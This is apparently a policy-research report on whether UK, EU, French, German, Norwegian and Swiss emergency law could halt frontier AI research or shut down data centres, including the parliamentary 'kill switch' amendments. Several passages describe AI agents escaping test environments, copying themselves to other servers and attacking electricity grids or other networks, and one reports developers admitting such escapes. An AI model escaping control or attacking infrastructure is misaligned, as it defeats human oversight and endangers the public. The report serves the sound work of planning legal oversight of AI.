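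The laboratories cannot freely reassign all this capacity, though. Epoch AI points out that they may lack operational control over chips that cloud partners use to sell their models. In 2025 such services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute, and the chips Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. To use these chips for research, a laboratory would have to negotiate with its partner and take them away from paying customers.

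Mistral will face a similar limit on its future data centres. Stanciuc reports that the companies that bought capacity in advance signed up for around five years with no early exit. Mistral therefore can't simply take that compute back for its own experiments.

Customers can run research agents without any such negotiation. An engineer at a Paris start-up who asks Claude to write and test training code may already be doing automated AI research on servers in Europe. The electricity use and cooling would look much like any other customer's, so officials would have to examine the requests to identify the research.

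## What could UK emergency law stop inside the UK?

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives British ministers a power broad enough to close an AI laboratory or a data centre. They can make temporary law without asking Parliament first if an emergency threatens serious damage in the UK. Parliament had floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks in mind when it passed the Act, so ministers would have to fit a warning about AI into wording meant for other kinds of emergency. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still in Parliament at the start of December 2026, would put large data centres under a regulator, but the government has refused to add a power to shut down AI systems.

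### The Civil Contingencies Act 2004

Part 2 works through emergency regulations, which the King normally makes by Order in Council on ministers' advice. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, the prime minister or another senior minister can make the regulations alone.

Section 21 sets three conditions for making emergency regulations. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it, which in practice means that existing legislation might be too slow or too weak. The need for them must be urgent.

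Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that "threatens serious damage" to human welfare or the environment in the UK or part of it. War and terrorism also count if they threaten serious damage to the UK's security. Damage to human welfare covers only loss of life, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption of communications, transport, health services or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. An AI system that might knock out the electricity grid would easily qualify, but a threat to national security alone would qualify only if it involved war or terrorism.

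Once ministers meet the conditions, their regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. Section 22 gives examples, including confiscating or destroying property with or without compensation, forbidding people to enter or leave a place, and banning "other specified activities". Regulations could therefore close an office in King's Cross, take possession of a cluster, or forbid anyone in London to run research agents. They could also require an engineer to send the command that stops the agents.

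Each measure in emergency regulations must be proportionate to the emergency. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act, and a court can strike them down for breaching it, so a company that lost a month's use of its chips could bring a claim based on its property rights. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying them is three months. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. They expire after 30 days in any case, but ministers can then make new ones, so a halt could last for months if Parliament kept approving it.

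An emergency under section 19 can be an event or situation outside the UK, as long as it threatens damage inside the UK, so a training run in Texas could qualify. But section 23 requires the regulations to specify the parts or regions of the UK in which they have effect, and nothing in Part 2 lets British officers act in Texas. The drafters would also need to choose the regions carefully, because regulations for London alone would not cover the Nebius cluster in Surrey or the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol.

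Ministers did not use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They relied on public health law and asked Parliament for a new Act, which it passed within a week. Officials would therefore have no recent precedent, and a court would have little case law.

### Whether a warning about AI would be enough

The Act can apply before any damage has happened, because it covers situations that "may cause" the listed harms. Whether it applies therefore depends on how specific and how close the danger is.

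If the AI Security Institute told ministers that a research system had escaped its developer's control, copied itself to British servers and begun probing the electricity network, that would almost certainly be an emergency, even if no one had lost power. The Institute's actual letter of 29 November 2026 is much weaker evidence, because it would be hard to infer from its general warning about safety methods that serious damage in the UK was about to occur, or that only immediate regulations could prevent it.

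An intermediate case is harder. The Institute might learn that a laboratory will start a fully automated research programme next week, and believe there is a one in ten chance that nobody will be able to control the result. Even if the harm might be months away, ministers could argue that the emergency exists now, because the Act defines an emergency as the threatening situation, not the damage that follows. That is a good argument on the wording, but the laboratory's lawyers would reply that a situation "threatens" serious damage only when the damage is reasonably likely, and that experts disagree about the odds.

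The minister must be "satisfied" that the conditions are met. A court would mainly ask whether a reasonable minister could have been satisfied on the evidence, rather than decide for itself whether AI was dangerous. Courts tend to defer to governments on safety and security. A dated warning about a named system, signed by the government's own experts, would probably be enough to meet this test.

Ministers could find it harder to show that emergency regulations would be effective than that the emergency was imminent. Regulations have to be appropriate for preventing, controlling or mitigating the emergency. If the dangerous system was in Texas, the company could ask what closing its London office would prevent. It could also quote the government's September 2026 statement that action confined to the UK would not stop models being developed elsewhere. Ministers would need evidence that the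 people or machines in Britain made a real difference to that project.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the Bill in November 2025, and it reached the House of Lords on 17 June 2026. It had not become law by 28 November, when Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords would return to the Bill on 7 December. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office promised that the government would pass the Bill and announced one more amendment, committing ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services.

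The Bill would extend regulations from 2018, which impose cyber security duties on essential services such as energy, water and health, to data centres above certain sizes. A minister described the sites covered as medium and large third-party data centres and "very large enterprise centres", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). In the Bill as introduced, the thresholds were 1 MW for third-party centres, which sell space or services to other organisations, and 10 MW for enterprise centres, which serve only the company that runs them. Size is measured by the power available to the computers.

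These thresholds would cover nearly all the commercial sites that matter for frontier research. But a company could run a private 9 MW cluster without being covered. At the ratio of chips to power at Sines, in Portugal, that cluster would have about 8,700 H100-equivalents, almost as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed letting the communications regulator, Ofcom, bring in smaller sites if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life. Her test depends on a site's importance to its customers, so it would not obviously cover a research cluster with no customers.

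Data centre operators would have to register with the regulator. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that they would submit key details such as names and addresses, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026). The government also moved to make Ofcom the only regulator for data centres, instead of sharing the job with Narayan's department. In an emergency, officials would therefore know more than they do now about where the larger data centres are and whom to contact. They could not learn from names and addresses alone whether a data centre was being used to serve customers or to develop a new model.

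The duty to report incidents would help only in some cases. Operators would have 24 hours to send a first notice of a serious incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. They would have to report some security breaches even if services kept running. An agent that broke out of its test environment and into the data centre's own systems could therefore trigger a report, but operators would not have to report an agent that found a much faster way to train models while doing exactly what its developer wanted.

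The Bill's strongest power, in its part on national security, would let the Secretary of State direct a regulated company to take particular steps against a cyber threat or incident, if those steps were proportionate and necessary for national security. When the government introduced the Bill, it gave closer monitoring and isolating high-risk systems as examples of such steps. The maximum fine for disobeying a direction was £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

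An order to isolate a system could come close to an order to stop research. If agents in a British data centre were attacking other networks, the Secretary of State could plausibly tell the operator to disconnect the customer's machines. It is much less clear that a direction could stop research that threatened nobody's network, because the Bill covers the security of computer systems, not what people build with them. A company could ask the High Court to decide whether ministers had used a cyber power for another purpose.

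The direction would also go to whoever the Bill regulates, which may be the owner of the building rather than the AI developer. Kidron tabled a separate amendment to find out whether the Bill's category of "relevant digital service" included large language models and chatbots. If it does not, ministers might have to act against a laboratory through the owner of its building.

Some directions would be secret. At committee stage in February, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could examine directions that ministers had redacted for national security reasons. The minister said yes, but Spencer raised that answer again in a point of order two weeks later, after receiving a letter (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026).

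### The attempts to add a shutdown power

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with the campaign group ControlAI on a new clause to give ministers a power designed for AI. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru MP and an independent sponsored it. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems in them. Even if Parliament had passed the clause, ministers would have had no shutdown power until they wrote those regulations.

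NC12 sets a demanding test. The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. The security or operation of a relevant computer network is compromised.
2. An AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" caused the compromise or contributed to it.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

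The first condition alone excludes most of what worries people about automated AI research. A laboratory could be weeks away from building a system that nobody can control, and no network would have been compromised. NC12 would require ministers to wait until one had been, whereas the Civil Contingencies Act lets them act on the threat of it.

The second condition is narrow because NC12 defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to providers and operators of essential services. Laboratories often keep their strongest models for their own staff. A research system that only a few hundred employees could use would probably not meet the condition, even if it ran in a British data centre and had broken into the National Grid.

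One way round this is to argue that a laboratory running its own large data centre has made the system available to an operator of an essential service, namely itself. The Bill would make large data centres essential services, so the laboratory would be such an operator. The argument would not work for a laboratory that rented its chips, because it would be using the operator's machines without giving the operator its AI. A minister facing an emergency would not want to depend on either reading.

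Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron proposed a revised version in the Lords, where the committee stage began on 1 September. Their clause, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), partly closes the gap. It covers compromises caused by an AI system "operating from data centres", whether or not the public can use it, so an internal research system could trigger the power. Ministers could then shut down the whole data centre but not the internal system alone, because the power over individual AI systems still applies only to those deployed on a substantial scale. The clause also still requires a compromised network.

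The preparation that both versions would have required may have been their most useful part. Data-centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting after a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The Lords version applied the same duties to large AI providers and set a maximum sentence of two years in prison for ignoring them. The Civil Contingencies Act gives ministers wider powers during an emergency, but it does not require data centres to rehearse an AI shutdown beforehand.

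ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* emphasises that the clause could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The definition would have had little practical effect, because it appears only in a duty to publish a report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, not in the test for a shutdown.

Kidron's separate proposal for "red lines" dealt more closely with automated research. Developers of some AI products would have had to show that their systems could not improve or copy themselves to an extent that put the data in them at risk. The AI Security Institute would have had to approve each product before anyone could offer it in the UK. But a laboratory would not have needed approval for a self-improving system that it used only internally.

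### The government's refusal and the campaigners' case

The Bill that the Commons sent to the Lords did not include NC12. On 16 June, the House had debated the Bill's remaining amendments and rejected another new clause, on digital sovereignty, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). With a majority that large, NC12's chances depended more on the government's attitude than on who sponsored it.

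The Cabinet Office said on 11 September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a report in which a spokesperson told the BBC that a block inside Britain would not stop people in other countries from building or misusing the same models. The BBC concluded that the kill switch proposal could continue through Parliament but was unlikely to become law. When the Prime Minister's Office described the Bill on 30 November, it mentioned data centres, faster reporting and tougher fines, but no shutdown power.

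Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence, agreed with the government on this point. He said that switching off access to a model would "do little to protect you" because superintelligent systems built in the United States would still overwhelm Britain.

The campaigners made their main arguments before the refusal, but those arguments suggest a reply. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026) reports that Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. Sobel compared the harm that uncontrolled superintelligent AI could do with a nuclear strike and called the gap between the threat and Britain's preparedness "untenable". Both were talking about protecting Britain from an attack, not about stopping AI development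 worldwide, which was the Cabinet Office's subject.

The government is right that a British switch cannot stop American research, but whether Britain should be able to switch off a dangerous system on its own soil is a separate question. In the months before the refusal, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted that their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems. If such an attack came from a British data centre, shutting the centre down could help a great deal, provided the agents had not yet copied themselves elsewhere. The Cabinet Office's statement was about blocking access to models and does not address that case.

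Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the shutdown power but told ITPro that it solved only half the problem. He wants Britain to depend less on foreign technology companies. His company would gain from such a policy, but his argument has some merit because British officers cannot shut down machines outside the UK.

Ministers accepted that the Bill should deal with AI in some way, and in October they tabled their own clause. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a broad power to inspect developers and require tests, even when the firms are abroad.

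### Other ways to stop work in Britain

Several older statutes could stop part of the research without any declaration of emergency.

| Power | Who uses it | What triggers it | What it can stop | Where it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act 2003, section 132 | Secretary of State, through Ofcom | A threat to public safety, public health or national security | All or part of a provider's communications network or service | UK |
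| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, section 22 | A health and safety inspector | A risk of serious personal injury from a work activity | The activity, immediately if necessary | Great Britain |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Secretary of State | A national security risk from someone gaining control of a company or asset | The deal, or certain uses of what the buyer gained | Mainly the UK |
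| Export Control Act 2002 | Secretary of State | A risk to national security, among other grounds | Transfers of controlled technology | Mainly transfers out of the UK |

The Communications Act is the most useful of these. If a researcher in London is directing agents in Texas, ministers could have Ofcom order a network provider to cut the office's connection. They would not need to enter the building or prove that an emergency was about to occur. But the researcher could carry on from home or over a mobile phone unless the order covered those networks too. An order that broad would also cut off many other people.

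A health and safety inspector would have a harder time. Prohibition notices exist for dangers such as unguarded machinery, and the inspector would have to explain how a computer program risked serious injury. An employment tribunal could cancel the notice.

The investment law applies only when there is a transaction. It could apply when a foreign company buys a British laboratory, and perhaps when a developer rents a new cluster, because gaining the right to use an asset can count as gaining control of it. It does not apply to a laboratory that carries on with its existing staff and chips. Export controls could make it illegal to send weights or code abroad once ministers had added them to the list of controlled technology. This might slow a company that wanted to move its work, but it would not affect copies already in California.

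The Energy Act 1976 and the Electricity Act 1989 give ministers emergency powers over electricity, but neither allows them to disconnect a working data centre because of the research inside. The 1976 Act lets them restrict the supply and use of electricity in an emergency that affects fuel or electricity supplies. The 1989 Act lets them give instructions to power companies, but the civil emergencies it covers are those likely to disrupt electricity supplies. Regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act could order the disconnection, since they can contain almost anything an Act could. Even then, most data centres have batteries and diesel generators that keep the machines running when the grid fails, so officers would probably have to go inside and switch those off too.

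Parliament can also pass a new law in a day. On Saturday 12 April 2025 it took the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act through every stage to keep the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe alight. The Act let ministers tell a steel company how to use its plant, and let them enter the site by force if the company refused. A similar Act could require an AI company to stop work, with longer prison sentences than emergency regulations allow and without their 30-day limit. If Parliament could meet, the Civil Contingencies Act might be needed only for the first day or two.

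### What officers could close, and what would continue

In the earlier example, a researcher in London directs agents on a cluster in Texas for a company based in California. Under emergency regulations, officers could lock the researcher's office, take the laptop and forbid the researcher to direct the agents from anywhere in the regions covered. If the regulations banned a type of work instead of naming companies, nobody would first have to work out which Alphabet subsidiary employs DeepMind's staff.

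The regulations could exempt safety research, which makes up much of Anthropic's known research in London. This would take some care, because the same experiment can show how a model deceives its users and how to make it more capable. Officials from the AI Security Institute might have to approve projects one at a time.

The cluster in Texas would keep running, and colleagues in California could take over the researcher's work. Any delay would depend on how much of the project only the London staff understood.

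If the cluster were instead at the Nebius site in Surrey, and the researcher and the company stayed where they are, officers could enter the building and shut down the chips. This would stop that project's agents and experiments, even if the company in California objected. Ministers could keep the machines switched off, or confiscate them if that was proportionate.

Nebius rents chips to many other customers, who might be using them for drug research or a hospital's software, so officers would need the operator's help to find the right racks or would have to shut them all down. Meanwhile, the company could restart the agents in the United States, perhaps in Texas, if it had spare chips there. After 30 days, ministers would have to make the regulations again or let the researcher back into the office.

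## What could EU and national emergency law stop inside the EU?

National governments hold most of the power to stop AI research inside the EU. EU institutions could probably adopt a temporary ban covering all 27 member states, but national officers would have to enforce it. France, where Mistral has its headquarters, could close a laboratory or data centre in a serious enough emergency. It has no shutdown law for AI, so it would have to use general public-order powers. French and EU orders would have no legal force in Norway, which has more AI capacity than any EU country.

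### Who gives the order and who carries it out

The EU has very few officers who can compel anyone to do anything, and none whose job is to switch off a data centre. Europol, its police agency, cannot arrest people or search buildings on its own authority, because the treaties leave coercive measures to national authorities. The Commission's competition inspectors can enter a company's offices, copy its records and seal a room, but they need help from the national police if the company keeps them out.

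A government can also refuse to comply. In May 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop mining lignite at Turów immediately while it considered a complaint from the Czech Republic. Poland kept mining, so in September the Court began fining it €500,000 a day. The mine was still running when the two countries settled in February 2022. An EU halt to AI research could fail in the same way if a government decided that keeping its cluster running was worth the fine.

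A halt ordered from Brussels would go through roughly these steps:

1. A testing institute, an intelligence service or a developer warns the Commission or a national government.
2. Governments share what they know through the Integrated Political Crisis Response, the EU's arrangement for coordinating in a crisis. It gives nobody power over a company.
3. The Commission proposes an emergency measure, and the Council of the EU, where a minister from each country votes, adopts it.
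4. The EU publishes the measure in its Official Journal. If the measure is a regulation, it binds companies directly.
5. The government of the country where the cluster stands sends officers to serve an order on the operator.
6. The operator's engineers stop the research and shut down the machines. Officers check that they stay off.

A national government that already has a suitable power can send its officers without waiting for the EU to act, which might save a week or more. The company could challenge the EU measure in the EU courts and the national order in the national courts. In France, a judge has 48 hours to rule on an urgent claim that an order violates a fundamental freedom, so the government would need to have its evidence ready when it issues the order.

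### Article 122

Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the EU's most flexible emergency power. It lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular if "severe difficulties" arise in the supply of certain products. The same article is the legal basis for SAFE, an EU loan scheme for buying weapons. Finabel (2026), a research centre for European armies, discusses the article's wording in its analysis of SAFE.

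Only the Commission can propose such a measure. The Council then votes by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single country could therefore veto a halt, even if it hosted most of the research affected. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that the European Parliament is not involved.

The article does not mention bans, but the Council has already used it to impose one. On 12 December 2025, nine days after the Commission proposed the regulation, the Council prohibited the return of frozen Russian state assets worth up to €210 billion, against the votes of Hungary and Slovakia. The Council argued that if Russia got the money back, it would spend more on the war and on hybrid attacks against EU countries, which would indirectly damage the European economy. The Council could similarly argue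 that halting the research would protect the economy, because an AI system outside human control might attack banks and electricity grids.

Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), by the lawyers Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp, argues that the asset freeze breaches the treaties. Their main objection is that the freeze was really foreign policy, for which the treaties normally require unanimity. That objection would be weaker against a halt to research inside the EU. But they also point out that courts look at a measure's main purpose. An AI halt would mainly be meant to keep people safe, so a company could argue that public safety is mainly a matter for national governments, or that the EU should use ordinary legislation, on which Parliament votes.

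The Council has interpreted "economic" broadly before. In 2022 it used Article 122 to make member states cut peak-hour electricity consumption by 5%, and to create a framework for supplying vaccines and other medical goods in a health emergency. Völkerrechtsblog's *Courageous or Naïve about the Reparations Loan for Ukraine?* (2026) notes that the EU has used Article 122 frequently in recent years. Parliament has challenged SAFE in court, partly to limit this practice.

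PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The European Parliament's challenge to SAFE* lists urgency, exceptionality, temporariness and solidarity as conditions for using the article. A ban of a few weeks on a named system that threatened payments or electricity could plausibly meet them, but a permanent ban on automated AI research probably could not. Companies and national authorities would have to treat even a regulation with a doubtful legal basis as valid until a court suspended or annulled it. Annulment often takes more than a year, by which time the emergency might be over.

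The treaties' other emergency clauses would be less useful here. Those listed in *'Emergency Powers' of the European Union* concern capital movements, sudden arrivals of migrants, state aid and financial help for member states.

### The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2747* (2024), aims to keep goods, services and people moving across borders and to prevent shortages. Its purpose is not to act against dangerous companies, although its name suggests such a power. The EU adopted it after member states closed borders and restricted exports of protective equipment early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It has applied since May 2026.

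The Council can activate the Act's emergency mode for up to six months at a time, on a proposal from the Commission. The Council must first have evidence that a crisis is obstructing free movement in a way that affects vital services or economic activity. A warning that a laboratory might lose control of its research would not meet this test unless the danger was already disrupting the single market.

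None of the Act's tools can stop an activity. The most forceful is the priority-rated request, in which the Commission asks a company to put orders for scarce goods ahead of its other work, but the company "remains free to refuse". The Commission can also ask companies about their stocks and production. It must set a deadline of up to 20 working days, and companies can decline if answering would seriously disrupt their business. According to *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?*, the original proposal would have let the Commission instruct companies, but the EU changed it significantly before adoption.

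The Act also leaves national security to the member states and excludes semiconductors and electricity. So it would give the Commission no control over AI chips or their power supply, even in a shortage.

Once the emergency mode is active, the Act could hinder a halt. It forbids member states to restrict cross-border services when doing so causes shortages of those the Council has listed as essential in the crisis. If the Council had listed cloud computing, a company might argue that closing a French data centre unlawfully cut off its customers in Belgium. The French government would reply that the Act does not affect its responsibility for national security. It would probably win, but it would have to spend time arguing the point during an emergency.

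### French emergency powers

France has several powers it could use, each with a different trigger.

| Power | What triggers it | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of emergency (1955 law) | Imminent danger from serious breaches of public order, or a public calamity | Council of Ministers | 12 days, unless Parliament extends it |
| National security alert (2026 law) | A serious and current threat to national security or allied defence needs | Council of Ministers | Two months, unless Parliament extends it |
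| National requisition | A current or foreseeable threat to the population or essential activities, among other grounds | Council of Ministers; prime minister alone for urgent defence needs | As long as necessary |
| Local public-order powers | An urgent, observed or foreseeable threat to public safety that the prefect's usual means cannot handle | Prefect | Until the danger to public order ends |
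| Exceptional circumstances | A crisis that the government cannot handle under existing law | The responsible authority, subject to review by the courts | As long as strictly necessary |

The state of emergency is the best known of these, but it works better against people than against machines. *Loi n° 55-385 du 3 avril 1955 relative à l'état d'urgence* (Légifrance, 1955) lets the interior minister confine a person to a particular town, keep them at home for up to 12 hours a day, take their passport and forbid them to contact named people. The minister needs serious reasons to think that the person's behaviour threatens public security and order. A researcher who ignored an order to stop dangerous work might meet that test, but the case would be much harder to make against 300 people who had done nothing more than go to work.

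It would be hard to close the laboratory itself under this law, because its power to close premises covers theatres, bars and meeting places. If the emergency decree expressly allows searches, police can enter an office used by a suspected person and copy data from the computers there. If they cannot finish copying during the search, as might happen with a large store of training data, they can take the computers away. But a search is meant to gather evidence about a threat, so a company could object if police used one to empty a data centre.

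The newest power comes from the French Parliament's *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), a military planning law that created the national security alert. During an alert, a government decree can make it possible to require authorisation for physical or remote access to the sites, networks and systems of designated operators. These are organisations whose disruption could seriously harm the economy or society, as well as national security. Operators must also report without delay any incident that threatens their continuity.

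The competent authority would give an opinion, based on a background check, before anyone was authorised to log in to a designated cluster. Officials could advise against a researcher they considered dangerous, but the law does not say that they could refuse access themselves. It also gives them no express power to switch the cluster off, and an AI agent already running inside it would not need to request access. The access rules also depend on an implementing decree. *France's Updated LPM Is Law* (2026), from the defence newsletter Großwald, makes the same point about the law's powers over stockpiles and procurement.

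Requisition has a broader trigger because the threat need only be foreseeable. A 2023 reform allows the French government to requisition any person, company, property or service (Dupont, 2024, *L'indispensable réforme des réquisitions du Code de la défense*). Requisition is meant to obtain what the state needs and cannot get in time by agreement. France requisitioned airline services in 1991 during the Gulf crisis, and in 2022 the government authorised the requisition of helicopters to fight forest fires.

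The government could requisition engineers to shut down a complicated cluster safely, or requisition the cluster itself to study a dangerous model. Requisitioning chips only to leave them idle would be harder to justify. The state must also pay for damage that a requisition directly causes, which could be a large sum for a data centre full of expensive chips.

The prefect, who represents the national government in each département, may be able to act fastest. In an urgent case, France's local government code allows the prefect to requisition property and services and to order any useful measure until the danger to public order has ended. This could cover an order to switch off a cluster, even if the government has not declared an emergency. The order would have to be proportionate, and the prefect would need to show a threat to public safety, such as an AI system attacking a hospital. A general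 worry about faster AI research would be a weak basis.

Once a serious cyberattack is under way, France's defence code also lets state services, including the national cyber agency, enter the computer systems behind it to neutralise its effects. If AI agents in a French data centre were attacking the electricity grid, the agency could intervene in the systems they were using. It could not use this power against research that had not led to an attack.

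If no statute were sufficient, the French government could rely on exceptional circumstances, a doctrine that French courts developed during the First World War. Its most relevant recent use was in May 2024, when the prime minister blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during deadly riots. The state of emergency there allowed the interior minister to cut off online services that incited or glorified terrorism (Conseil d'État, 2024), but the government blocked TikTok for a different reason.

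The Conseil d'État's *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access* sets three conditions for the government to go beyond the statutes: the block had to be essential to deal with particularly serious events, no less restrictive technical measure could be immediately available, and the block could last only until officials found and introduced one. The court, France's highest for administrative cases, accepted that the riots were exceptional and that the prime minister had reason to act. But it found the block unlawful because he had imposed it for an indefinite period without tying it to the search for an alternative.

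The TikTok ruling suggests that an order to stop all work at a data centre for 72 hours, while experts found a way to isolate the dangerous system, would be more likely to survive in court than an order to close the site until further notice. The government would also have to explain why it could not stop only the research and leave customer services running. A court may give its final ruling long after the measure has ended. In the TikTok case, the prime minister lifted the block after about two weeks, and the ruling came the following year.

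### Germany and Ireland

In Germany, a government worried about a particular cluster would probably start with the police law of the state where it stands. In North Rhine-Westphalia, home to the JUPITER supercomputer, police can take necessary measures against a concrete danger to public safety. German courts require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is greater. That rule would help the government if experts saw a small chance of a catastrophe, but officials would still need specific facts about the danger. Bavaria, where Anthropic and OpenAI have Munich offices, also allows its police to act earlier against some threats.

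Stopping AI research on the JUPITER supercomputer may not require emergency law. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that buys supercomputers, helped pay for JUPITER and allocates some of its computing time. EuroHPC and the German operators control access to the machine, so they could suspend a research project. This is one of the few cases in which an EU body could help stop AI research without sending police, though staff at Jülich would still have to stop the computer program.

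Ireland has fewer ready-made powers. Its constitution's emergency clause covers war and armed rebellion, so a peacetime halt would need ordinary legislation. The Irish parliament can pass a law overnight, as it did in February 2013 to liquidate the bank that had taken over Anglo Irish Bank. A law against AI research could reach the Irish subsidiaries of OpenAI and Anthropic and the large cloud data centres around Dublin. Closing the subsidiaries would barely slow research, but closing the data centres might slow it more if some of them were running research agents.

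### Norway and Switzerland

Even a single-market regulation does not apply in Norway until the EEA Joint Committee has added it to the EEA agreement and Norway has made it part of Norwegian law, sometimes with its parliament's consent. The EU adopted its general data protection law in April 2016, and the committee added it 27 months later, in July 2018, a delay that would be far too long for an emergency halt.

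An Article 122 regulation might never become part of the EEA Agreement, which covers the single market and related policies but not the EU's general economic policy. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act is marked "Text with EEA relevance", so it could be added. But officials could not use it to halt a Norwegian cluster, since they cannot use it to halt one inside the EU either.

Norway's Security Act lets the government make any decision necessary to stop an activity that poses more than an insignificant risk to national security interests, even if other laws permit the activity. In 2021 the government used this power to stop a Russian-controlled company from buying Bergen Engines, which maintained engines for the Norwegian navy. The government could probably use the same power against a data centre if it had evidence that the research there was dangerous to Norway. The EU could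 ask Norway to issue such an order but could not force it to.

Switzerland is outside the EEA, so the Joint Committee has no role there. The Swiss constitution lets the federal government issue temporary emergency orders against an existing or imminent threat to public order or security. The government used this power in 2023 when it supported the takeover of the bank Credit Suisse. Swiss ministers could also use it to stop research in Zurich, but they would have to decide for themselves that the threat was serious enough.

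Switzerland and Norway can copy an EU measure voluntarily. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland adopted the EU's first sanctions within about a week, and Norway followed in March. They could adopt an AI halt in the same way if both governments agreed with it. In the meantime, a company could move its work from an EU data centre to a Norwegian one if it had access to chips there.

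### Registers of data centres

Officials need to know where a cluster is before they can send anyone to it. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power must report each year to an EU database, with details including their owner, operator, location and electricity use. At the ratio of chips to power at Sines, 500 kW supports only about 485 H100-equivalents, so the requirement covers any cluster that could train a large model.

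However, the database was designed for energy policy and does not identify AI chips or the customers who use them. Annual reports can miss newly opened sites. The Commission publishes only combined figures, and data centres used exclusively for defence or civil protection are exempt. Many operators failed to report in the first round, in 2024. Euronews' *What is the EU doing to regulate data centre expansion?* (2026) reports that Europe plans to triple data centre capacity within seven years, which would leave officials with many more sites to track.

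The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, adds a register of cloud and data centre companies, which the EU's cybersecurity agency maintains. It lists their main addresses, contact details and internet address ranges, which would help an official reach an operator at night. But it covers companies that provide services to others, so it can leave out a data centre that a company runs only for itself. Developers must also notify the Commission of their largest models under the AI Act, but officers could not work out which building to enter from a model's name.

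An EU authority therefore could not find the relevant racks from any single register. Officials could combine the energy reports with information from grid operators to find the buildings, then ask cloud companies which customers rent the most chips. An Article 122 regulation could require cloud companies to answer within hours. Without one, the Commission would probably have to rely on national authorities and voluntary replies.

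### A halt at Mistral

Mistral's main French data centre is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, in the département of Essonne. If Mistral's agents escaped from a test and began attacking other computers, the prefect of Essonne could order the company to disconnect them or shut the site down. Gendarmes could enter if the company refused, and the government could requisition Mistral's engineers to identify the right machines. The company's leaders are in Paris, so officials could also directly order them to stop the research.

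A halt to research that had not yet caused harm would be harder to defend. Suppose Mistral planned to let agents design and train its next model without human approval, and French experts thought humans might lose control of it. The prime minister could cite exceptional circumstances and ban the project for a few days. Mistral would argue in court that officials could have required human approval for each experiment instead. If that requirement would remove the danger, the ban would probably fail the test from the TikTok case.

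Any order should distinguish research from customer services, since both may use the same data centre. Mistral's engineers could stop training runs and research agents while leaving the company's public chatbot online. Officers would need access to the scheduler's records to check that the research had stopped, because a customer's coding agent can look much like one of Mistral's own research agents.

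French officers could not enter the data centre Mistral plans in Borlänge, Sweden. Mistral might move its experiments there once it opened, unless Swedish authorities also acted. An Article 122 regulation would be most useful here because it would ban the same work in both countries, though French and Swedish officers would enforce it separately.

### A halt at an American laboratory's Paris office

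The prefect could try to close Google DeepMind's Paris office, and a nationwide order could forbid the staff to do the work from home. Police might seize their laptops during a search. These measures could stop the Paris team from directing research, but the agents and experiments would be harder to reach because they probably run in Google's American data centres.

The 1955 law lets police use a computer at the search site to view data on another system that computer can access, so they might be able to read files on a cluster abroad. That would help them investigate, but the law does not authorise them to take control of the cluster. Google could cancel the Paris logins and give the work to colleagues in California.

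An EU-wide regulation would stop the Paris staff from moving the work to Google's offices in Dublin or Munich, but they could still take a train to Zurich and log in from there. France could prevent researchers from leaving by placing them under house arrest during a state of emergency, but it would need serious grounds against each one.

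## Can European law reach AI research done abroad?

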